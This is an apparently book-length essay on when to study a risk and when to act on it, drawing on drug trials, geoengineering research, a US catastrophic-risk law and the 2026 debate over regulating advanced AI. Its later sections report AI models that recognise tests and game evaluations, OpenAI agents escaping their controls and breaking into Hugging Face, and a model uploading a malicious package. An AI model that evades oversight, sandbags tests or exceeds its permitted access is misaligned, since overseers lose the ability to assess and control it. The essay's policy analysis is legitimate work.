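In 1997 the clinical pharmacologist Lewis Sheiner argued that the numbered phases obscure a more useful distinction between learning and confirming. A confirming trial tests a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain dose works better than a placebo. A learning trial measures how the effect varies with the dose and the patient, so it has to include several doses and varied patients. Sheiner described good drug development as two cycles of learning and confirming. Developers first learn what dose people can tolerate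 and confirm that it shows some promise, then learn how best to use the drug and confirm that its benefits outweigh its harms in a large group. He thought that developers relied too much on confirming, which can show that one dose works without showing whether half of it would work as well.

Confirming a result requires fresh data. Suppose a company tests four equally good doses, each on a similar group. One group will do best by chance, and on average its dose will look better than it really is by about one standard error, the typical size of a chance error in such a result. If the company then uses the same data to show how well that dose works, it will exaggerate the effect.

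Cox draws a similar lesson from machine learning, where programmers often train one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. A system that uses the same data to choose an action and to estimate its value tends to overestimate that value. He recommends that organisations also separate the people who make policy from those who evaluate it. His argument holds even if everyone is honest, whereas the Red Book's case for separate roles depends on people having motives to distort the evidence.

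### Trials that join the phases

An adaptive design lets investigators change a trial while it is running, for instance by dropping a dose or stopping early, under rules they fix beforehand. The rules matter because each additional analysis of the data increases the chance of a false positive. If investigators test a useless drug at the usual 5 per cent standard after each fifth of the patients, and stop at the first significant result, they have about a 14 per cent chance of concluding that the drug works. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, they have to set a stricter standard for each analysis.

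Pfizer and BioNTech put all three phases of their Covid-19 vaccine trial under one plan. They still tested in sequence, first comparing candidate vaccines in small groups, then choosing one and expanding to about 44,000 people without stopping to design a new trial. Meanwhile, the American government paid several vaccine makers to begin mass production before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. If one failed, the government would lose its money, but nobody outside a trial would have received the vaccine.

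Britain's RECOVERY trial made research part of routine hospital care. From March 2020, ordinary hospitals assigned consenting Covid-19 patients at random to different treatments. By June the trial had shown that dexamethasone, an inexpensive steroid, reduced the death rate among patients on ventilators from about 41 to 29 per cent. It also found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing. Because the hospitals had to treat these patients anyway, assigning treatments at random added little work and produced knowledge that ordinary care would not have.

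The RECOVERY trial worked because its main outcome, whether a patient was alive after 28 days, was known quickly and measured in thousands of patients. A governing body trying to prevent a single catastrophe has neither quick results nor many cases to learn from.

### Stage gates in geoengineering research

A stage gate is a decision point that a project must pass before its next step. Stage gates have been important in research on plans to cool the planet (solar geoengineering), such as the spraying discussed earlier.

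In 2010 British research councils funded a project called SPICE to study the idea. Its engineers wanted to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. The test posed little physical danger, but the councils required it to pass a stage gate, a review with five criteria. Two concerned safety and compliance with the law. The other three required the team to explain its purpose clearly, think through the later uses of the technology and find ways to learn what the public thought of it. An outside panel wanted more work on these three, and the councils postponed the test in September 2011. The project's leader cancelled the test the following May, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application by people connected with the project. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

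Ten years later, Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight in northern Sweden to test equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected. An advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted the Swedish public, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

A gate is a decision on whether a project may go forward. An exit condition is a finding that should end the research, for example that every workable version of spraying would disrupt the monsoon. In 2021 a committee of the American national academies proposed a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years that would include such "exit ramps". It is best to agree on them before funding begins, because once a programme has staff and laboratories, the people who know most about whether to stop it would lose their jobs if it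 ended.

Opponents of the research think that gates and exits won't stop it from leading to deployment. They argue that research creates experts, companies and officials with an interest in deployment, and that the prospect of a remedy weakens the will to cut emissions. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and others called for an international agreement under which governments would refuse to fund the technology's development or allow outdoor experiments. Supporters reply that a government in a climate emergency might start spraying anyway, and would do more harm if nobody had studied it. Edward Parson and David Keith proposed in 2013 that governments permit very small experiments and declare a moratorium on large ones, so that small studies would not lead to deployment.

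The cancelled tests are some evidence against the slippery slope, since both projects stopped before spraying anything. But both were small and no industry depended on them, so we can infer little from them about how easily a government could stop a programme with thousands of employees and its own aircraft.

Research and deployment are also harder to separate than the gates imply. Alan Robock and other climate scientists argued in 2010 that researchers could not measure the climate's response to spraying without nearly full deployment, because a small effect would be lost in natural variation. Researchers can learn a good deal about particles from computer models and small releases, but less about the monsoon. Stopping is also harder at that scale. If spraying had hidden a large amount of warming, a sudden stop would let the warming return within years. Exit conditions for late phases therefore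 need a plan for reducing the spraying slowly, which a small experiment does not need.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022 the United States passed a law that separates study from operation for global catastrophes in general. The law gives the Secretary of Homeland Security one year to report to Congress on the risks, and requires another report every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must also list possible threats, even very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade.

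The operational part is a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe. The Secretary must add it as an annex to existing federal emergency plans. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much.

Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote the assessment at the research organisation RAND. One of them was Robert Lempert, who helped develop robust decision making. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates the assessment's publication to about the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline. According to RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), the assessment examines six threats and hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and artificial intelligence.

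The law does little to turn the findings into action. It sets no deadline for the annex. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. If the annex is never issued, neither deadline takes effect. The law also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate assessments and reports.

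No finding in the assessment triggers a response, either. In this report, the Secretary must recommend legislation where appropriate, but only to support further assessment. A separate provision covers recommendations for carrying out the strategy. By the standard of *Science and Decisions*, the assessment should have started from the choices that Congress and the agencies face rather than from a list of threats.

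An earlier version of the bill linked the risk assessment more closely to the government's plans. U.S. *Senate Report 117-254* describes an interagency committee that would have assessed the risks and then reported on whether the government's continuity plans were adequate for each one. The law as passed doesn't create that committee or require anyone to check the plans against the risks.

FEMA keeps some of its plans off public systems, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the strategy has got, and the absence of a published annex would prove little. But the wider system looks weak. The OECD finds that American homeland security has no unified process for connecting what it learns about emerging risks to strategy, policy and budgets. CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* reports that in 2026 a panel appointed by President Trump proposed making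 FEMA smaller and leaving states to lead after disasters. That would be a difficult time to prepare for a catastrophe in which the states themselves have stopped functioning.

The law's one clear merit is that it made someone responsible for assessing these risks together and set a deadline, and the assessment now exists. The law requires the next one by December 2033. The interval between assessments is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too long for a new technology or a pandemic.

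### How to tell whether each phase is working

A learning phase succeeds if it improves a later decision, while an operational phase succeeds if the risk falls or the body becomes better able to cope with the event. Measures that suit one phase can do harm in the other, and people can game nearly all of them.

| Measure | Suits | In the other phase | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasts | Learning | Good forecasts protect nobody if no one acts on them | Forecast only easy events |
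| Decisions changed | Learning | Staff may abandon a plan that works | Claim credit for choices already made |
| Key uncertainties settled by a date | Learning | Tests may interrupt the response | Pick easy questions |
| Risk reduced | Operational | Researchers may favour a remedy before testing it | Start from an inflated estimate |
| Response time | Operational | A fast start may be in the wrong direction | Start the clock late |
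| Coverage | Operational | Many people may receive a remedy that doesn't work | Serve the easiest people to reach |
| Tested readiness | Operational | The body may prepare for the wrong threat | Rehearse a known script |

Calibration means that events happen as often as the forecaster says they will, but it isn't enough by itself. In the imagined region with 100 episodes of volcanic unrest, 10 of which led to an eruption, a forecaster who said "10 per cent" every time would be perfectly calibrated but of no use to a mayor. A forecaster who used the gas readings would say 31 per cent in 26 episodes and 3 per cent in the other 74, and would be just as well calibrated. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.075 against 0.090. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an eruption as 1 and no eruption as 0, so lower is better.

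Counting changed decisions can also reward the wrong people. In the running example, the body would respond to a 10 per cent threat unless it learned something reassuring. The 80 per cent test is therefore useful only when the result is negative, because the body can then avoid a response it probably doesn't need. A positive result only confirms the plan. If managers judged testers by how many threats they found, they would reward results that changed nothing. A better measure is whether someone wrote down, before each study began, what the body would do after each possible result.

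The most important measure of an operational body's success is how much it reduces the risk, but for rare events nobody can observe this directly. Suppose a programme's managers claim to have halved the risk of a catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent a year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90 per cent if they were right and 82 per cent if the programme had achieved nothing, so a decade without one is little evidence that the programme worked. Operational bodies therefore have to rely on substitutes such as response time and coverage, which are useful only to the extent that they track the risk.

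The US swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976 shows how that connection can fail. It achieved the highest coverage of any flu campaign the country had run, but the disease wasn't spreading. Response times are easier to falsify. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some English ambulance services had altered the recorded times of calls that missed an eight-minute target.

Exercises can also give a misleading picture of readiness. The United States had held two large national exercises before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024), and a Senate report still found its agencies largely unprepared. FEMA now runs one every two years, and the Congressional Research Service describes the one planned for 2024 as combining a hurricane in Hawaii with cyberattacks in Guam. The number of exercises shows activity,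 but an exercise measures readiness only if the participants can fail it, which usually means that they don't know the script and someone outside the agency reports what went wrong.

### What separation protects and what it costs

Researchers who must show an effect on the risk every year will tend to find threats and recommend remedies. A protected learning phase lets them report that a danger is smaller than people feared, or that a favoured remedy doesn't work. It also gives them time to test unpromising ideas before anyone asks how many lives those ideas have saved. The RECOVERY trial's finding that hydroxychloroquine didn't help gave doctors a reason to stop using it, even though the finding protected no patient directly.

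The same protection can keep a study going when nobody needs it. Researchers studying the Christmas Island pipistrelle could meet every reasonable standard for research, with careful surveys and published estimates, while the bats disappeared. If a learning phase has no deadline for a decision, its staff can always name another uncertainty, often a real one, as a reason to continue.

Knowledge also gets lost as it passes from one group to the next. In 1976, the swine flu threat sounded more certain with each step up through the government. No one had to lie for this to happen, because each person passed on a conclusion and left out some of the doubt.

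Governing bodies can also learn some things only by putting their plans into practice. A planner can calculate how long an evacuation should take, but a rehearsal will show which bridges jam and which hospitals have no drivers. A body that finishes its research before rehearsing will discover these problems late, perhaps during the emergency.

Cox makes the most ambitious case for learning through action, pointing out that computers now solve hard problems in small steps, much as Lindblom's administrators did. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, compares the reward with what it expected, and adjusts. For a large class of problems, this process reaches the best policy even though the program starts without knowing how its actions affect the results. Small steps are therefore compatible with careful optimisation, and finding a good policy doesn't always require lengthy study.

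The mathematical guarantee holds only if no choice is irreversible or fatal, because the learner must always be able to try again. Sparse, late feedback, which Cox raised as an objection to Lindblom, is also a problem, even when everyone shares the same goal. One of Cox's rules is to advance slowly when results are better than expected and retreat quickly when they are worse. With a threat like the Greenland ice sheet, results might look better than expected for decades after the damage was done, so the signal to retreat would come too late.

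He lists several methods for learning safely. A learner can keep its changes small, but this works only if small changes don't cause sudden large effects, so it fails for most tipping points. When the effects of a change are very uncertain, the learner can fall back on a policy known to avoid disaster, if one exists. In a companion paper summarised by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the economist Kip Viscusi also favours incremental investment where effects may be irreversible. This is sensible for sunk costs, but a series of small investments may be too slow against a threat with a deadline.

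Cox's advice is more useful for remedies than for catastrophes. A government can't repeat a pandemic to find the best policy, but it can measure how quickly its laboratories work, compare regional evacuation drills and learn from other countries' experience. He asks organisations to write down what they expect a policy to achieve and check that against what happens. Many don't, and some respond to disappointing results by putting more money into the original plan. Others replace a policy before carrying it out properly. Cox accepts that human organisations differ from software, so his rules are suggestions rather than results about governments.

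### When to separate, and how to hand over

Finishing research before acting makes sense when people can study the question without carrying out the response, when a plausible finding would change the decision, and when the response would still work after the delay. This is most valuable for a remedy that is dangerous or hard to reverse, such as a new drug or stratospheric spraying. There is little reason to delay rehearsing a known, safe remedy that needs practice, such as an evacuation.

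Letting the phases partly overlap is often better than separating them completely. In the staged version of the running example, preparation accounts for 10 of the total cost of 50. If the threat has a 10 per cent probability of being real, a body that prepares while a study is still under way has a 90 per cent chance of wasting that 10, for an expected waste of 9. Each percentage point of effectiveness that the response keeps by being ready sooner is worth 1, so overlap is worthwhile if waiting for the study to finish would reduce its effectiveness by more than nine percentage points. At a probability of 50 per cent, that threshold falls to one percentage point.

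Separate roles make sense when the people who decide stand to gain from a particular finding and the assessors can finish in time. They work poorly in an emergency in which the facts change daily and each message between the groups takes a day. Even then, one person can advise and another decide, as long as they sit in the same room and a third person reviews the results later.

Where a body does separate its phases, it needs a handover rule. This has a broader task than a trigger, because it has to end the study even if no indicator ever moves. It should settle the following points before the study begins:

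- Which findings would lead the body to act, and which would lead it to drop the matter.
- The last date for a decision, counted back from the lead time. If that leaves three years and the handover itself takes six months, the study has to end after two and a half.
- What happens if the study is late or inconclusive. Without a default, an unclear result becomes a decision to wait.
- Who decides, and with what money. The 2022 Act named someone to assess the risks but left that person without authority to act on them.
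- What the operators receive. They need the full range of estimates and the reasons for doubt, and preferably some of the researchers, who can explain what the report left out.
- How the question can be reopened. As the work on double explore-then-commit showed, a single planned return to a rejected option can recover much of what a permanent choice loses.

The date should be the hardest of these to change. Researchers who ask for an extension should have to say what they expect to learn and what would be lost by waiting, and someone else should decide. In an emergency, the operators may also need to take over early. The orange-bellied parrot's recovery team could act quickly because it had kept breeding the birds while still studying them.

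## The dispute over evidence and action on advanced AI

A handover rule works only if researchers can finish their studies before the threat changes. Companies may release several new advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems during a single study. Governments and researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime.

### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. These systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations.

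Evidence about AI can also become less reliable over time. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss a dangerous capability. In the running example of a 10 per cent threat, a negative result from the 80 per cent test brought the probability below the action threshold of 6.25 per cent. Suppose a dangerous system now recognises the test half the time and behaves well when it does. The test then detects only 40 per cent of real dangers, and a negative result lowers the probability only to about 7.7 per cent. That is still above the threshold, so the test can no longer change the decision.

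### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the most advanced AI models, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The dispute is over what counts as evidence and who has to produce it, since few people would disagree with either statement in general.

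Newsom also commissioned a study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which gave a broad answer to the first of these points. In medicine, officials can often insist on randomised trials. The science of testing AI is too immature for that, so Bommasani and colleagues would also accept simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and the history of other technologies. A government could then act on a well-supported prediction before anyone has been harmed. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, such as publishing safety information, reporting harmful events and protecting whistleblowers.

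Outside researchers need protection too. Many AI companies forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try this to test how well the safeguards work. In May 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates asked for a legal safe harbour for people who do this in good faith.

Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that the evidence available today is biased, so a government that waits for evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and unprecedented ones leave no record. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from people with ties to them. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it didn't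 disclose.

To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, whereas process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these rules produce the missing knowledge.

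They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and commissioning independent risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, South Korea three, and Britain and the United States one each. No country they reviewed fully required independent assessments.

The case for making these rules compulsory is strong, because a company that honestly investigates its products' risks may be worse off than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down a product's dangers, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

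Process rules also tend to cost little, which lowers the probability of harm needed to justify them. But a report is useful only if someone reads it and might act differently as a result. Collecting documents can also replace action, much as officials in 2020 mistook having plans for being prepared. Critics have the opposite worry, that reporting will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

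California has since tried the approach. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It took effect in January 2026.

### The fear of acting too early

Some opponents of early regulation doubt that anyone can estimate the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have large effects but reject the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. In an earlier book, they argued that the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI isn't a meaningful number, because there are no past cases to check it against. They concluded that governments shouldn't act on such speculative estimates.

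Critics are right that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no track record. But a government that does nothing also makes a judgment about probability, since inaction makes sense only if the risk is small enough to leave alone. The lack of past cases makes that judgment just as hard to check.

Others fear that established companies will use regulation against their rivals. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, argues that a handful of companies are using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. The danger that worries him is cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* similarly complains that lobbyists used stories about human extinction to push for burdensome rules and unreasonable liability. It accepts that the cybersecurity risk is now legitimate but warns that this gives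 the same lobbyists a stronger argument.

New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* raises the more general worry that frightened democracies resort to emergency powers and that fear can turn the law into tyranny.

These are good reasons to write rules carefully. The European Union's AI Act is an example of how even a process rule can miss the events it was meant to reveal. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving the most powerful models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out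 tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI finds that only the last category, harm to property or the environment, could plausibly cover the break-in.

But the mistake is fairly easy to correct, because legislators can amend a definition. Bommasani and colleagues argue that early choices shape later ones for a long time, and they see this as a reason to build safety in from the start. It is equally a reason to avoid early rules that will be hard to change. They recommend that governments plan to update the thresholds for who a rule covers, and replace the measure itself if necessary. California's law also addresses part of the complaint about incumbents, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

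Fear of overreaction can also be a reason to act sooner. In *Going faster will only slow AI down*, the columnist John Thornhill warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a public backlash and excessive regulation. Someone who dislikes emergency laws may therefore prefer modest rules written before a disaster.

### The fear of acting too late

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks concern about over-regulation is badly out of proportion. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She argues that most badly designed rules would slow AI down unintentionally, and that a worldwide halt to AI development would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time.

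In *When AI is subject to less regulation than your fridge*, former British attorney general Richard Hermer reaches a similar view without claiming to know how large the risk is. He writes that nobody would let a manufacturer sell a toaster with a 10 per cent chance of electrocuting its owner. The comparison shows why people shouldn't have to prove a danger before regulating it. But a buyer can choose another toaster, while rejecting advanced AI may mean giving up medical advances that nothing else would bring as soon.

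The LessWrong forum contributor wolajacy (2026) argues nearly the opposite of Grace in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. In wolajacy's view, recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. A pause would therefore probably turn into a long decline, and wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

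A simple comparison shows where they disagree. Suppose a pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe by r but has a probability q of becoming permanent. Let L be the loss from the catastrophe and V the value of everything that advanced AI would otherwise have brought. Ignoring the cost of a temporary delay, the pause is worthwhile if

rL > qV

If permanently losing the technology would be as bad as extinction, a pause that cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent is justified only if it has less than a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent. If the loss would be a tenth as bad, the pause is justified even if it is 49 per cent likely to become permanent. Grace's view therefore holds if permanent loss of the technology is unlikely or much less bad than extinction, while Wolajacy's requires it to be both fairly likely and very bad.

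Nobody has good evidence about q. Austria has banned nuclear power since 1978, which shows that a democracy can reject a technology for decades, but other countries kept building reactors and the knowledge survived. A worldwide pause would remove that backup. Investors' reactions to one company's short delay in November 2026 are weak evidence of how they would respond to several years without progress.

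### How fast society should adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how fast society should adopt a new technology while still learning about its risks. The technology raises productivity in many industries but might prove open to disastrous misuse, and some industries may be unable to stop using it if misuse occurs. In their model, society becomes more confident that there won't be a disaster as time passes without one, so the best policy is usually to adopt the technology gradually at first and then faster. Companies that don't bear all the losses from a disaster will adopt it too quickly.

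Their most surprising result is that faster technological growth can justify slower adoption. Suppose a technology would earn 10 this year and 30 next year, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If it is, it will earn nothing next year and cause a loss of 120, four times what it would have earned. Anyone who adopts it this year can't stop. If research will show before next year whether it is dangerous, adopting now gains 10 but adds an expected loss of 12, so society should wait. If the technology would earn only 20 next year, the possible loss, still four times as much, would be 80. The expected loss from adopting now would then be 8, less than the gain of 10, so society shouldn't wait. Faster growth increases the possible loss next year but not the earnings society gives up by waiting this year.

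In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans objects that such results depend on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can discover harms only by using it, they learn nothing about those harms by waiting. Gans finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. The table applies both assumptions to the faster-growing technology.

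| Policy this year | How people learn about the danger | Expected result over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | From research | 27 |
| Adopt for a tenth of uses | From that use | 26.8 |
| Adopt everywhere | From use, too late to stop | 25 |
| Wait, then adopt next year | Nobody learns in time | 15 |

The limited trial does almost as well as waiting for research, because it reveals the truth while exposing society to only a tenth of the loss. But if even limited use could cause the whole disaster, the result falls to 16. Gans's argument is therefore persuasive for harms that appear on a small scale and people can survive, such as bad medical advice or lost jobs, but weak for a catastrophe that a single system could cause. If the system becomes more capable every few months, the passage of time isn't reliable evidence either, because last year's safety record comes from a different system.

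### If-then commitments

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous may still agree on what to do if it does. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), before he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make it very hard for users to get that help.

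Companies adopted this kind of trigger quickly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, although most of these promises remain voluntary. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Supporters of the idea had hoped companies would act like this, without waiting for proof of danger.

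Delaying a model is harder than adding safeguards to it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The company also argued that capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected and that governments had been slow to act.

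The argument about competitors has some merit. In the running example, a response that averts 80 per cent of the loss has an action threshold of 6.25 per cent. If one company pauses at the same cost while its rivals carry on, and so averts only 8 per cent of the loss, the threshold is 62.5 per cent. Evidence that would justify a pause by every company might therefore not justify a pause by one.

But Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise, and a government that had relied on the promise as a reason not to legislate would have lost that protection without any say. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, objected that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic replaced the fixed rule with a promise of regular reports on its models' risks.

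### Evidence and action in 2026

The summer of 2026 gave governments and companies much more evidence. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents at OpenAI began escaping their controls in May and broke into other companies' systems in July. They say that OpenAI first acknowledged this publicly at the end of July, and that outside investigators found in August that it was worse than the company had implied. The writers campaign against building superhuman AI, so they have reason to present OpenAI's conduct harshly. But if their dates are right, the public learned of the first escapes more than two months after they happened, which supports the case for compulsory reporting.

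Anthropic's models were also involved in incidents. Akshay Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

People drew different conclusions from these events. Hermer credits an Anthropic researcher's resignation and the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in with finally bringing the issue to public attention. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Yascha Mounk asked Kaplan, a technology entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, about the break-in. Kaplan called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compared it with an alien landing.

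Both responses are partly reasonable, because the incidents are evidence for two separate claims. They are strong evidence that agents can exceed the limits their developers set, because agents did so. They are weaker evidence that AI could destroy humanity, because careless testing might produce similar incidents even if extinction was never likely. A government can require better containment without accepting the second claim. Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* argues that talk of extinction distracts people from lesser dangers that also call for regulation.

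The companies responded within months. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and more in September. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, which moved from November to January. Some headlines described this as a delayed release. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

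Amodei presented the six-week delay as a precaution, saying that no incident had prompted it. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the company was still willing to slow down without being bound to. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the delay achieves its purpose. Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This sets a review date but lets the company decide what counts as satisfactory.

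Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so at least this delay didn't frighten investors. The delay also came amid mounting criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners, which Anthropic may have wanted to answer.

Governments took fewer new steps. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Amodei has since called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and let regulators block the release or training of models they considered too dangerous. In Britain, an attack that apparently used AI forced the work and pensions ministry offline in November. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* quotes the prime minister, Andy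 Burnham, as saying that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm".

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained binding powers to demand information from the makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue. But the law had set that date in 2024, before the incidents. California's reporting law was also in force before they happened. The new evidence quickly led to voluntary measures, but legislators had passed the binding ones before they had that evidence.

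### What more study could settle in time

Whether a government should wait for more research depends on which question the research would answer.

| Question | Could study answer it soon? |
|---|---|
| Do companies follow their own safety rules? | Yes, if auditors have access |
| How often do agents leave their limits? | Largely, if companies have to report it |
| Does a particular model have a dangerous capability? | Partly, because it may recognise the test |
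| Will today's safety methods work on far more capable systems? | Only partly, until someone builds such systems |
| Could development resume after a long worldwide pause? | Hardly, because nobody has tried one |
| How bad is it to lose the benefits of AI, compared with extinction? | No, because this is mainly a question of values |

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on several of these questions, so experts are unlikely to agree on it soon. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. It also reports that Amodei estimates the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a 50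 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

A government doesn't always need to know which of them is right. In the running example, a measure that cost 2 and averted a tenth of the loss was worthwhile at any probability above 2 per cent. If a reporting rule had similar costs and benefits, all three estimates would justify it, and only someone as sceptical as Kaplan would object. A halt to all advanced AI development would cost far more, so whether the probability is 5 or 50 per cent could determine whether it is justified.

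People also disagree about how much time there is to act. Christiano sees a reasonable chance that within a year companies will build systems much better than humans at almost everything. He doubts that current risk assessment would reveal dangers early enough to respond, and wants companies to stop developing more powerful methods until their security and safety work catches up. In *AI #194*, the blogger thezvi reports that many people moved their forecasts earlier in November, after METR published a study of how fast AI is accelerating AI research. Thezvi takes the danger seriously but thinks some of them overreacted, and advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029.

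Legislation takes a long time compared with these forecasts. California took 16 months to go from commissioning its study to bringing a reporting law into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. If Christiano's shorter timeline is right, a law that a government starts drafting now will probably come too late, and officials will have to rely on powers they already have. If the world still looks normal in 2029, officials who started in 2026 will have had time for both the study and the law.
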